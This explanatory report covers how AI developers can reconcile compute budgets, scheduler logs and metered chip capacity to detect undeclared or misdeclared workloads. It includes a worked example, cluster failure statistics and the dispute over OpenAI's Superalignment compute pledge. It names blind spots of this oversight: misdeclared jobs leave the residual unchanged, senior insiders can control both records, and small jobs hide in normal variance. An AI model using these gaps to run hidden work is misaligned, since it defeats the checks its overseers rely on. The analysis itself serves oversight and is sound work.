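# How precisely AI developers' compute budgets can be reconciled, and what size of undeclared workload that can reveal

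## What does it mean to reconcile an AI developer's compute budget?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build and run their models on very large numbers of specialised chips. Computing power, or compute, is costly and teams inside a company compete for it, so managers approve a compute budget for each team or project. Reconciling a compute budget means comparing it, and the records that follow from it, with what the chips did, and then explaining any difference. Bookkeepers do much the same when they check a cash book against a bank statement. The method needs two independent records of the same quantity, because a record will always agree with a copy of itself.

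People who work on AI risk are interested in reconciliation because unexplained chip time could mean that somebody ran undeclared work. The cause may well be mundane, such as a faulty meter or a test job that someone forgot to label. It could also be an employee using an unreleased model for something the company never approved. Whether reconciliation could reveal such a case depends on how much chip time it used and how exact the records are.

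### Chips, hours and operations

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor that does the arithmetic of AI models efficiently. A server holds several chips, and a cluster is a group of connected servers and their supporting equipment. A chip-hour is one chip reserved or running for one hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip-hour as the industry's standard billing metric, but a fairly coarse one. When a developer owns several generations of chip, a total in H100-equivalents is more useful, with a chip that has twice the rated speed of an H100 counting as two.

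Chip-hours measure time. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI models perform in enormous numbers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula that connects time and work:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a workload achieves, is the difficult term because it varies widely. Baker and colleagues put it at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and programming, and note that training commonly reaches about 50%. An H100 has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. One chip-hour therefore yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP at 40% utilisation and a tenth of that at 4%, for the same bill.

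Even the count of operations can vary with what is included. Training software often computes an intermediate result twice because repeating the calculation is quicker than fetching the answer from memory. "Hardware FLOP" includes this repeated work and "model FLOP" excludes it, so two honest engineers can report different figures for the same job. Chip-hours avoid this problem, which makes them easier to reconcile inside a company.

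*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) divides the chips' work into four stages of a model's life: design, in which researchers try out architectures, algorithms and datasets; training, in which a model learns from a large dataset; enhancement, which refines the trained model with less data; and deployment. Running a trained model to get answers from it is called inference. Much inference serves customers, but staff also run models internally, including unreleased ones. The design stage consists mostly of experiments, and a team often chooses its next experiment based on the result of the last.

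A program called a job scheduler decides which of these jobs run and on which chips. A researcher submits a job and requests a number of chips. The scheduler holds the job in a queue, assigns chips when they become free, and logs the job's start and end times, the chips it used and the account that submitted it. The scheduler may also stop a running job to free its chips for a more urgent one, which is called preemption.

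### One project, four records

An imaginary developer has 1,000 chips and an accounting period of 100 hours, so it has 100,000 chip-hours to explain. One of its teams wants to make a model better at reading long documents. The project leaves traces in four places.

The **approved budget** comes first, before anything has run. The team asks for eight experiments of 2,500 chip-hours each, and the research director approves the total of 20,000 chip-hours.

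Next, the staff who manage the cluster turn the plan into an **allocation**, which lets the team use up to 250 chips at a time. Over 100 hours, that allows at most 25,000 chip-hours, though teams seldom use their full allocation. The limit is higher than the budget because the staff expect gaps between jobs, when someone else can use the team's chips.

The **scheduler log** shows what ran under the team's account. All eight experiments finished faster than planned, using 2,000 chip-hours each. An attempt that crashed used another 1,400, bringing the log total to 17,400 chip-hours.

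**Metered capacity** is an independent count of the chip time that the hardware could supply, here 100,000 chip-hours. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bill can provide this count. Heim and colleagues judge that billing data is highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter. A developer that owns its data centres must build the count itself, for instance from an inventory of chips and from electricity meters on the servers. Metered capacity doesn't show which project used the chips. A meter can show that a server drew power at three in the morning, but not that the work involved long documents. Metered capacity can therefore be compared only with the log for all teams together.

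### Plan against actual, capacity against recorded use

These records permit two comparisons that are easy to confuse.

*Plan against actual* compares a team's approved budget with its entries in the log. Managers use it to check whether the team used the compute it received, and whether it did the work it proposed. The long-document team used 17,400 of its 20,000 chip-hours, 13% under budget, and its jobs match the eight experiments on its list.

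*Capacity against recorded use* sets metered capacity beside the log for the whole cluster, to find out whether every chip-hour has an explanation. Budgets do not enter into it. The identity is:

capacity = declared use + known losses + idle time + residual

Declared use is chip time that went to approved or reported work. Known losses are hours that produced nothing for a recorded reason, such as a server under repair or a job that crashed. Idle time is time when chips were available and no job ran on them. The residual is what remains. Each chip-hour goes under one term only, so the team's 17,400 hours split into 16,000 of declared use and 1,400 of known losses. For the whole cluster, suppose the figures are:

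100,000 = 83,000 + 6,000 + 9,000 + 2,000

The identity is true by definition, since the residual is whatever the other terms leave over. The residual is informative only when someone measures capacity, losses and idle time separately. A developer that calculated its idle time by subtraction would get a residual of zero every month.

Suppose that a member of the team runs another 5,000 chip-hours of work for a private purpose, on chips that would otherwise have been idle. If no approved or reported use includes the work, it is an *undeclared* workload. If it appears in the log as another long-document experiment, it is a *misdeclared* workload, meaning one recorded under a false purpose. The director might also have approved a vaguer budget, such as 30,000 chip-hours for "long-document research" with no list of experiments. Compute granted on such terms is *research slack*.

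| The extra 5,000 chip-hours | Plan against actual, detailed budget | Plan against actual, vague budget | Capacity against recorded use, either budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared | Log stays at 17,400 of 20,000; nothing to see | Log stays at 17,400 of 30,000; nothing to see | Residual rises from 2,000 to 7,000 |
| Misdeclared | Log shows 22,400 of 20,000, with jobs that match nothing on the list | Log shows 22,400 of 30,000; nothing stands out | Residual stays at 2,000 |

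A vague budget weakens the comparison of plan against actual but does little other harm. If the budget lists eight experiments, the misdeclared work pushes the team 2,400 chip-hours over budget and leaves entries that somebody would have to explain. If it lists only "research slack", the team is still 7,600 chip-hours under its limit and there is no list to check. The residual is the same in both cases because it is calculated without the budget. However, an investigator trying to explain a residual of 7,000 would get little help from a vague budget in finding out what each team had planned.

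Undeclared work may still be noticed even when research budgets are loose. A small residual doesn't prove that all declarations are accurate, since misdeclared work leaves the residual unchanged. For this reason, Baker and colleagues separate the goal of verifying that declared uses are accurate from that of verifying that known data centres have no undeclared large-scale uses. They adapted this division from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that a state's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have since adopted the same goals for a monitoring device that would help show that no undeclared workloads ran.

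Another goal of the framework is to verify that nobody has hidden chips. The identity cannot help with this, because the residual excludes work done on any chips missing from the capacity figure.

We also can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether 7,000 chip-hours is a lot. An auditor would ask whether the amount is material, meaning large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts, while an engineer would ask how much the residual varies in an ordinary week.

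### Why anyone wants this

A company might reconcile its compute to avoid waste, but there is also a security argument for doing so, which concerns insiders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation focused on the arrival of very advanced AI, considers how a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a state using AI systems that surpass top human experts. People inside AI companies are well placed to do this because they can use the most capable models before anyone else, and perhaps versions without guardrails, the training and monitoring that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Forethought considers insiders, especially senior executives, the most significant threat to an AI project's information security.

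Compute matters here because the number of copies of a model that can run at once depends on the chips available. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if the systems are as efficient as the human brain by then. A private workforce anywhere near that size would use a lot of chip time.

One remedy is transparency about who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, so that others can notice illegitimate use and step in. For high-stakes settings, including AI research, Forethought wants this information to go to trusted outsiders, with redacted versions for the public. Independent auditors should have deep enough access to verify it.

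This argument supports visibility into who uses compute and for what, but reconciliation also requires checking that the record is complete. Every entry in a list of users and purposes can be accurate while other entries are missing. Comparing the list with the cluster's capacity is a way to test for missing entries, which is why reconciliation is relevant to the worry about coups. Reconciliation is harder when the worry is about executives, because the scheduler log and the capacity figures are no longer independent if one person is senior enough to control both.

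### "Compute accounting"

The literature has a name for this sort of exercise, but the name has meant several things.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, used the term "compute accounting" to mean something close to ordinary bookkeeping. CSET observed that many large companies already log compute by project, but without a common standard, and that in some cases divisions of the same company measure it differently. Generally accepted accounting principles let a lender compare the books of two firms, and CSET wanted similar standards for compute, partly to help organisations manage their budgets and partly to make oversight of AI possible.

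For Heim and colleagues, compute accounting meant estimating how much compute a cloud provider's customer had consumed. They wanted such estimates for regulation, because a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, and a provider could not flag such a run without some idea of its size. They also use "compute budget" to mean the computing power of a customer's rented cluster multiplied by the hours of access. This is capacity in the identity above, rather than a plan that a research director approved.

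Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for how developers should count cost and compute when a law applies only above a certain level of either. The principles are intended, among other things, to reduce opportunities for strategic gaming.

Baker and colleagues changed the term's meaning, as they acknowledge in a note. They use it to mean both estimating how much compute was used and comparing the sources of compute with its uses, to make sure that the sources are legitimately accounted for. The idea predates their July 2025 report. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, credit it to Baker's forthcoming work. They explain that a data centre's operator would argue that a given number of chip-hours went to verified activities and that too few are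 left over for a violation. In the imaginary cluster, 2,000 chip-hours are left over. On H100s at 40% utilisation, these would yield about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so anyone who trusts the other figures can rule out a larger undeclared job at that utilisation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) uses the term in the same sense, for a developer that wants to prove it trained no model above a given size.

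This newer meaning is the one that matters for finding undeclared work. But it comes from thinking about rival states, and two of its features do not fully apply to a company checking itself.

One is the treatment of utilisation. An inspector from a rival state has no reason to trust the developer's scheduler log. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest, as one option, starting from verified FLOP and working back to chip-hours on the assumption that the developer ran its jobs efficiently. The long-document team's 16,000 chip-hours of finished work ran at 40% utilisation. An inspector who assumed 50% would account for only 12,800 of them, and the other 3,200 would look unexplained although nobody did anything wrong. To avoid such false alarms, Baker and colleagues propose more realistic estimates, or technical help so that the developer can reach the assumed efficiency. A company that can rely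 on its own log counts in chip-hours throughout and doesn't need this conversion.

The other is scale. Baker and colleagues want to detect uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they accept that small deployments could fall within the margins of error of physical sensors. An insider's project might be far smaller than the uses they want to detect.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler check for enforcing American export controls. A cloud provider adds up all of a customer's jobs for the reporting period and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed. This is similar to comparing capacity with recorded use, but for one customer instead of a whole cluster. They class such audits as novel and of medium effectiveness, based on their judgement rather than an empirical test.

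## Why do approved research budgets say so little about what will be run?

The long-document team in the imaginary cluster had a budget of eight experiments, each of a known size. Research budgets tend to be less specific, though seldom because of careless management. A director who approves compute usually knows who will use it and roughly what for, but not exactly which jobs they will run, because those depend on results that don't exist yet.

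### How teams get their chips

Developers can grant research compute in several ways, and a large developer may well use more than one. A standing quota lets a team use up to a certain number of chips month after month, so the director approves a limit rather than specific jobs. Individual researchers may also have a small allowance to try ideas without asking anyone.

Large training runs are the best documented research compute. Leadership reserves a block of chips for several weeks, and because so many other people must do without those chips, somebody has to write down the model's size, its training data and an expected end date. Emergency reallocations are probably the worst documented. Leadership takes chips from one group for another within days and amends the budget afterwards, if at all.

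The systems that insiders have described for dividing compute at Google and OpenAI settle how much each person or team can use, but not what they will run. David Luan, who worked on large models at Google, recalled in a 2024 interview on the *Latent Space* podcast that researchers there had credits to spend on chips, and that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called dividing chips inside his company "pain and suffering" in a 2025 podcast interview. Senior leaders there split compute between research and products, and the heads of research then divide the research share.

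### Why nobody can list the experiments in advance

A hyperparameter is a setting that a researcher picks before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model's internal numbers change at each step. Theory is a poor guide to the best values, so researchers try many in a batch called a sweep.

Suppose the long-document team wants to test four learning rates with four different proportions of long documents in the training data. It gives each of the 16 combinations a short run of 20 chip-hours. The team then trains the best four again in longer runs of 80 chip-hours each, and the best of those in a run of 320. Each round uses 320 chip-hours, so the sweep uses 960.

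The team can put that total in its budget, but it can't list the jobs. There are 1,820 ways to choose four combinations out of 16, and any of those four could be the finalist, so there are 7,280 possible lists. Each has 21 jobs and uses 960 chip-hours.

This is still an easy case, because the team fixed its rule beforehand. An auditor could apply the same rule to the first-round results and check that the right four combinations continued. Research is rarely so obedient. Imagine these odds once the first round is over:

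| What the first round shows | Chance | Total chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beats the existing model, so the team stops | 40% | 320 |
| The sweep goes to plan | 30% | 960 |
| The best learning rate is at the edge of the range, so the team shifts the range and repeats the round | 20% | 1,280 |
| The sweep goes to plan but suggests a new idea, which needs a 2,500 chip-hour experiment | 10% | 3,460 |

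The team uses 1,018 chip-hours on average. A director who doesn't want the team asking for more every week approves 3,460, so the team uses an average of 29% of its budget. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical result falls from the average, is about 900 chip-hours, so an extra 900 chip-hours of undeclared work would be hard to distinguish from chance variation using this team's total alone.

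A director can forecast research as a whole much better than any one team's share of it. For a hundred independent sweeps with the same odds, the expected total is 101,800 chip-hours with a standard deviation of about 9,000, which is 9% of the total, compared with 88% for a single sweep. In chip-hours, however, the standard deviation is ten times as large as for a single sweep. It could be larger still, because the sweeps may not be independent. One discovery can send several teams in a new direction in the same week.

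### How much of the compute is exploratory?

Work of this kind seems to take up the largest part of a developer's chips, so its vagueness matters.

The best-known estimate is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, used press reports about documents OpenAI had shared with investors to estimate that the company spent $3 billion on training compute, about $2 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6% of the $5 billion for training and research to the final training runs, which produced the released models.

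Final runs thus took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute bill and inference about 26%. The remaining two-thirds paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. That two-thirds is an upper limit on research slack, because a big synthetic-data job or a full-scale rehearsal can be planned as firmly as a final run.

The inputs are rough. The investor documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. They spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two; three would add another $1 billion. OpenAI's method of separating training from research is unknown. Even for GPT-4.5, a major release of the period, the estimate ranges from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. But even if the final runs cost twice as much as Epoch AI thinks, four-fifths of the research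 and development money still went elsewhere.

Two smaller Chinese developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu used the companies' stock-market filings to estimate that final runs took 22.6% of such spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They warn that these are shares of money, not of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs, so the same spending may buy fewer operations. For reconciling chip-hours, spending is a better guide than FLOP, since a rented chip costs the same whether or not it is busy.

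Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 ahead of its public share sale, gives a more recent figure of $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the total. Kahn also attributes $9.7 billion to computing and infrastructure for research and development, but that exceeds the entire compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

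Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures for compute spent on customers cover different things, so they don't establish that frontier developers spend about a quarter of their compute on customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays for the chips involved. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips on which Microsoft sold OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that counting or excluding such chips could change a developer's compute total by around 10–25%. It adds that the developer may not control these chips, so it may be unable to move them to research.

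### Priorities change faster than budgets

A budget can also go out of date before anyone uses it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (The Atlantic, 2023) that when ChatGPT became an unexpected success in late 2022, OpenAI redirected computing power from its research teams to handle the traffic. Research plans from that autumn would have been a poor guide to how OpenAI used its chips that winter.

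Anthropic had a comparable surprise in 2026, on a far larger scale. It typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Yet in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those of its long-term contracts. Its total compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to nearly $10 billion in the third (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). About half of the third-quarter spending therefore went on capacity outside the long-term contracts, though that capacity must have made up a smaller share of chip-hours because its price was higher.

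How this affects a reconciliation depends on whether anyone records the change. Suppose that after 40 of the 100 hours, the director of the imaginary cluster moves 100 of the long-document team's 250 chips to another team. The long-document team can then use at most 19,000 chip-hours instead of 25,000, and the other team gains 6,000. If the director amends both allocations with a date and time, an auditor can compare each job with the limit in force when it ran. If the director only messages the cluster staff, the other team may appear to have exceeded its limit by 6,000 chip-hours, although everyone followed instructions. The cluster's residual is the same in both cases.

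### OpenAI's 20% pledge

One public dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether a team received its compute. In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years.

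Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. His article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), relied on about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. They agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise, but one said the team never learned how the 20% was to be calculated. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year.

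The difference is large. Epoch AI reports OpenAI's own figures for its computing capacity, in terms of electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If the first figure stands in for what OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023, the team's share would have been as follows, had the team survived:

| Reading of the pledge | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
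| 5% of the 2023 capacity in each year | 10 megawatts | 10 megawatts |
| 20% of the 2023 capacity in each year | 40 megawatts | 40 megawatts |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 120 megawatts | 380 megawatts |

Many people came away with the last reading, but it doesn't fit the words "secured to date". On the middle reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while the team's share of the company's compute fell to about 2% by the end of 2025.

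"Secured" is no clearer, since it could mean chips that were running in July 2023 or all the capacity OpenAI had contracted, including chips not yet installed. The gap between the two can be wide at a fast-growing company, and outsiders usually can't measure it. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that even Anthropic's prospectus doesn't state how much of the company's contracted capacity has arrived or is in use.

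The recipient also changed. In August 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before. The promise was no longer to Superalignment alone, so work by other teams could count towards the total.

A scheduler log would have shown how much compute the team used, but not whether low use was due to refused requests or a lack of demand. A record of the team's requests, with the decision on each, would have distinguished the two. The most useful document would have been a dated inventory from July 2023, listing the capacity that counted as secured, its unit of measurement, and a schedule for the four years. Anyone could then have compared the schedule with the team's quota as it changed. None of these records requires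 a list of experiments, so OpenAI could have kept them and still left the researchers free to choose their own work.

The dispute is about a team that reportedly got too little compute, but an auditor looking for undeclared work, where somebody uses too much, needs the same information. Both require a fixed total and an account of who was entitled to what on which date. If a team's own members don't know their share, an auditor can hardly work out whether someone has exceeded it.

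### When software chooses the next experiment

Until recently, at least someone knew what the next job would be. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, are changing this. The agents also need their own chips. Suppose the chips for one researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day to rent.

In its study of 2024 spending, Epoch AI describes $2 per H100-hour as the general industry trend. At that rate, $2,400 would rent 1,200 chip-hours, so each day one researcher would account for more chip-hours than the long-document team's entire planned sweep. Any training jobs that the agents submit would add to this total.

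An agent with permission to submit jobs could run all three rounds of the sweep overnight. The researcher would approve a goal in the evening and find 21 finished jobs in the morning, or 60 if the agent had followed up a surprising result. The scheduler log might list all of them under the researcher's name, and they would be within the quota, so neither comparison would flag them. To check whether the jobs served the goal, an auditor would need the researcher's instructions and a log that separates agents' jobs from people's.

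### Counting exploratory work afterwards

If approvals can't describe exploratory work in advance, perhaps reports can describe it afterwards. The principles of Casper and colleagues suggest a similar approach, although they are meant for regulators.

Their first principle is to count all the compute that a developer spends "upstream" of the finished system, even if the system didn't strictly need it. They object to earlier guidelines that left out repeated calculations and discarded branches, because these omissions could let a developer make a large project look small. Their main example is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's widely quoted budget of $6 million for its V3 model excluded the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that helped produce it. Similarly, if the long-document team tried eight ideas and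 only one went into the next model, the compute for the other seven would count too.

Casper and colleagues call basic research a grey area, because a technique may end up in several models or in none. They would let developers use reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, but would require an itemised report that an auditor can check. The report would give the purpose of each activity, the calculation behind its compute and a justification for any estimate.

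A company could use much the same report to check its own cluster, with two changes. First, the report would have to include work done only to reduce risks to society, which the principles let developers leave out so that a threshold doesn't discourage safety research. Otherwise that work would appear in the residual. Second, the report would have to count each chip-hour only once, under the project that ran it, whereas a regulator may reasonably want an experiment that contributes to two models included in both totals. Counting by project also makes the grey area much less troublesome, because an auditor can accept "basic research on long documents" as a declared use without knowing which model will benefit.

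### The case for leaving slack alone

Many researchers would object, with some reason, that they need loose budgets to make discoveries. Denain and Wu argue that companies at the frontier face many plausible research directions and need to spend heavily to learn which ideas work at scale. A company further behind should be able to copy what those companies learn, although Denain and Wu's three data points are only weak evidence that it does. Epoch AI similarly notes that testing whether an algorithm scales well often takes a lot of compute.

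Prior approval would slow this down at every step. With 64 chips, each round of the sweep could take about five hours, so the team could start on Monday morning and have its answer by midnight. If the director had to approve each new list of jobs and replied the next morning, the answer would arrive on Wednesday afternoon. A researcher who runs a hundred sweeps a year would face that delay each time.

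On the other side, Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes smaller developers to be efficient and to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while richer ones may stick to familiar recipes. It gives the example of DeepSeek, which has produced several such ideas. But this is an argument for small budgets, which don't have to list individual jobs any more than large ones do. It gives no reason to think that DeepSeek's researchers would have done better if a manager had approved each experiment.

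A developer could keep this freedom and still improve its records by asking researchers and agents to state a job's purpose briefly when they submit it. This takes seconds and needs nobody's permission. It relies on the submitter's honesty, so it would help more with forgotten test jobs than with a determined insider. The developer could then require prior approval only for large requests. The limit would have to apply to projects rather than single jobs, because no job in the sweep uses more than 320 chip-hours, but a hundred sweeps would use more than the imaginary cluster can supply in 100 hours.

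## How much compute goes to jobs that fail, are cancelled or are preempted?

A job that the director approved may still not finish, because a chip breaks, a researcher decides that the result isn't worth waiting for, or the scheduler preempts it. The long-document team lost 1,400 chip-hours when its attempt crashed, but a large developer can lose more than a million in a single training run. The size of these losses hinders reconciliation less than the difficulty of predicting or recording them.

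### What happens when a large job stops

Each chip in a large training job handles part of the model or the data, and the chips must exchange results before continuing, so one broken chip can stop thousands of others. The job therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which training can resume.

Suppose a chip breaks 12 minutes after the last checkpoint. The other chips wait for its result until a person or software detects the failure. The operators, or more often their software, find the faulty server and replace it. The program then restarts from the checkpoint and repeats the lost 12 minutes of training.

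*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports how long these stages take at the Chinese company that owns TikTok. When a failure produces a clear error message, the company's systems detect it within about a minute and take another 2 to 15 minutes to find the cause. A job that hangs silently may write nothing to its log for 30 or 60 minutes. Restarting a job on 10,000 chips and repeating the lost work often takes more than 10 minutes.

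A job can resume sooner if it keeps its chips. In a test on 16,384 chips, Wan and colleagues needed 768 seconds to put a whole job back in the queue and restart it, but only 65 seconds to update its code in place. Waiting for other users can take even longer, because a large job can't start until all the chips it needs are free at once. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes staff submitting a new job by hand after every error. Once the cluster had opened to other users, each new job had to wait until enough servers were free.

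### Half an interval plus a restart

A failure is about equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work:

expected loss per interruption = checkpoint interval ÷ 2 + restart time

Multiplying by the number of chips gives the loss in chip-hours.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management software company Lablup, has measurements that can test this. Lablup studied a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips in late 2025, of which 480 at a time trained a language model. For most of the run, checkpoints were 133.5 minutes apart, so the formula predicts 1.11 hours of lost training per failure. Lablup measured an average of 0.98 hours over 23 abnormal stops. Loading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes on average, so each stop used about 1.5 hours in total, or about 730 chip-hours.

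More frequent checkpoints would have reduced the loss, though each save takes time. The Young–Daly formula, a standard rule for this trade-off, gives the best interval between checkpoints as √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). With 18 seconds per save and 56.2 hours between failures, that is 45 minutes, a third of the interval the operators used.

The best-known case is Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade software. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

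Assuming each interruption lost 15 minutes, the total loss was about 116 hours, or 9% of the period, which is 1.9 million chip-hours on 16,384 chips. Meta doesn't give the average loss per interruption, but it reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went on useful training, so the average must have been below 17 minutes. An average of 15 minutes is therefore plausible but near the top of the range.

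ByteDance has since done better: Wan and colleagues report up to 97% productive time in a three-month job on 9,600 chips, which leaves roughly 620,000 chip-hours unproductive. ByteDance keeps spare servers ready, and its software can save a checkpoint at every training step with less than 0.9% overhead, so a failure need not lose much work.

### Status labels

A research cluster also runs many small jobs, and the scheduler labels each one when it ends. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 4 million jobs over 11 months on two Meta clusters with about 24,000 chips in total. Both clusters used Slurm, a common scheduler. The shares below are for the larger cluster.

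| Slurm label | What happened | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The program ended normally | 60% |
| Failed | The program ended with an error code | 24% |
| Preempted | The scheduler gave the chips to a higher-priority job | 10% |
| Requeued | The scheduler put the job back in the queue | 2% |
| Timeout | The job reached its time limit | 0.6% |
| Node fail | A server stopped working | 0.1% |
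| Out of memory | The job needed more memory than it had | 0.1% |

The remaining 3% or so are presumably jobs with Slurm's other main label, "cancelled", which means that somebody stopped them.

The labels describe how a job ended, which is a poor guide to whether it did useful work. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of 7,399 jobs on another cluster, found that many reached their time limit. For some, this was planned, because a researcher can let a job run until the scheduler stops it and then continue from a checkpoint. A job can also hold chips for hours without using them. In the same study, such idle jobs took 2.82% of the reserved chip time, which the scheduler log would count as use.

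Slow chips also waste compute, but this loss has no label of its own. One slow server delays every other server in the job, but the job may still complete. Lablup cites a study in which such delays wasted 10.4% of all chip-hours in clusters that train language models.

One job's failure can interrupt others through preemption, which depends on how a developer ranks its jobs. When a large, important job fails at Meta, the scheduler restarts it quickly by stopping less important ones. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-chip job that failed and restarted 35 times, causing 548 preemptions of jobs with over 7,000 chips between them. If each preempted job lost half an hour of work, the average with hourly checkpoints, the total loss was about 3,500 chip-hours. Such preemptions accounted for 16% of the work lost to hardware failures on the larger cluster.

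### What studies of whole clusters have found

The oldest widely used figures come from Philly, a Microsoft cluster. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) examined 96,260 Philly jobs from late 2017. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined jobs from Helios, a data centre of the Chinese company SenseTime, and compared Helios with Philly. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) described the Japanese cluster SAKURAONE while a single project was using it to adapt language models to medicine.

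| Cluster | Period | Chips | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | October–December 2017 | Thousands | Cancelled jobs 37.7%; failed jobs 17.8% (Jeon and colleagues) or over a third (Hu and colleagues) |
| Helios | April–September 2020 | 6,416 | Failed jobs 9.3% |
| Meta's larger research cluster | 11 months, 2023–24 | 16,000 | Jobs that hit a hardware failure 18.7% |
| SAKURAONE | December 2024–March 2025 | 800 | Cancelled jobs 73.5%; failed jobs 0.3% |

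The rows in the table are not comparable enough to average or to read as a trend. Meta's figure covers the entire running time of every job that hit a hardware failure, although these were only 0.2% of jobs. A job that ran for seven days and then lost half an hour of work would add all 168 hours to the count, so the figure is far larger than the amount of work lost.

The two figures for Philly are harder to explain, since both teams analysed Microsoft's log for the same months. Hu and colleagues included about 7% more jobs, which seems too few to double the share. They point out that Philly retried failed jobs automatically and added the durations of the attempts together. The longest job took about 60 days over three attempts, including 25 days for the successful one. Counting each attempt as a separate job reduces the average duration from 28,329 seconds to 17,398. Combining attempts explains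 why Philly's jobs look so long compared with those of Helios, but perhaps not why the two teams disagree. The lower figure for time in failed jobs is more credible, because it comes from people who worked on the system and could compare the scheduler's records with each job's own output.

The clusters also had different rules and users. Helios didn't allow preemption, and Hu and colleagues count timeouts and server crashes as failures. On SAKURAONE, jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of jobs but 73.3% of chip time, so a few large cancelled runs could account for most of the cancelled chip time.

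Mistakes with units and definitions add to the confusion. Lablup reports that one group of failed retries used "35 GPU-hours", or 2.7% of total training time. Training took 1,294 hours, so 2.7% is 35 hours, but these must be hours of the whole 480-chip job, which means the retries used about 16,800 chip-hours. Wan and colleagues cite Meta as having a hardware failure every 2.78 hours while training Llama 3, but that figure counts interruptions of every kind, including planned upgrades. Hardware faults alone occurred about every four hours.

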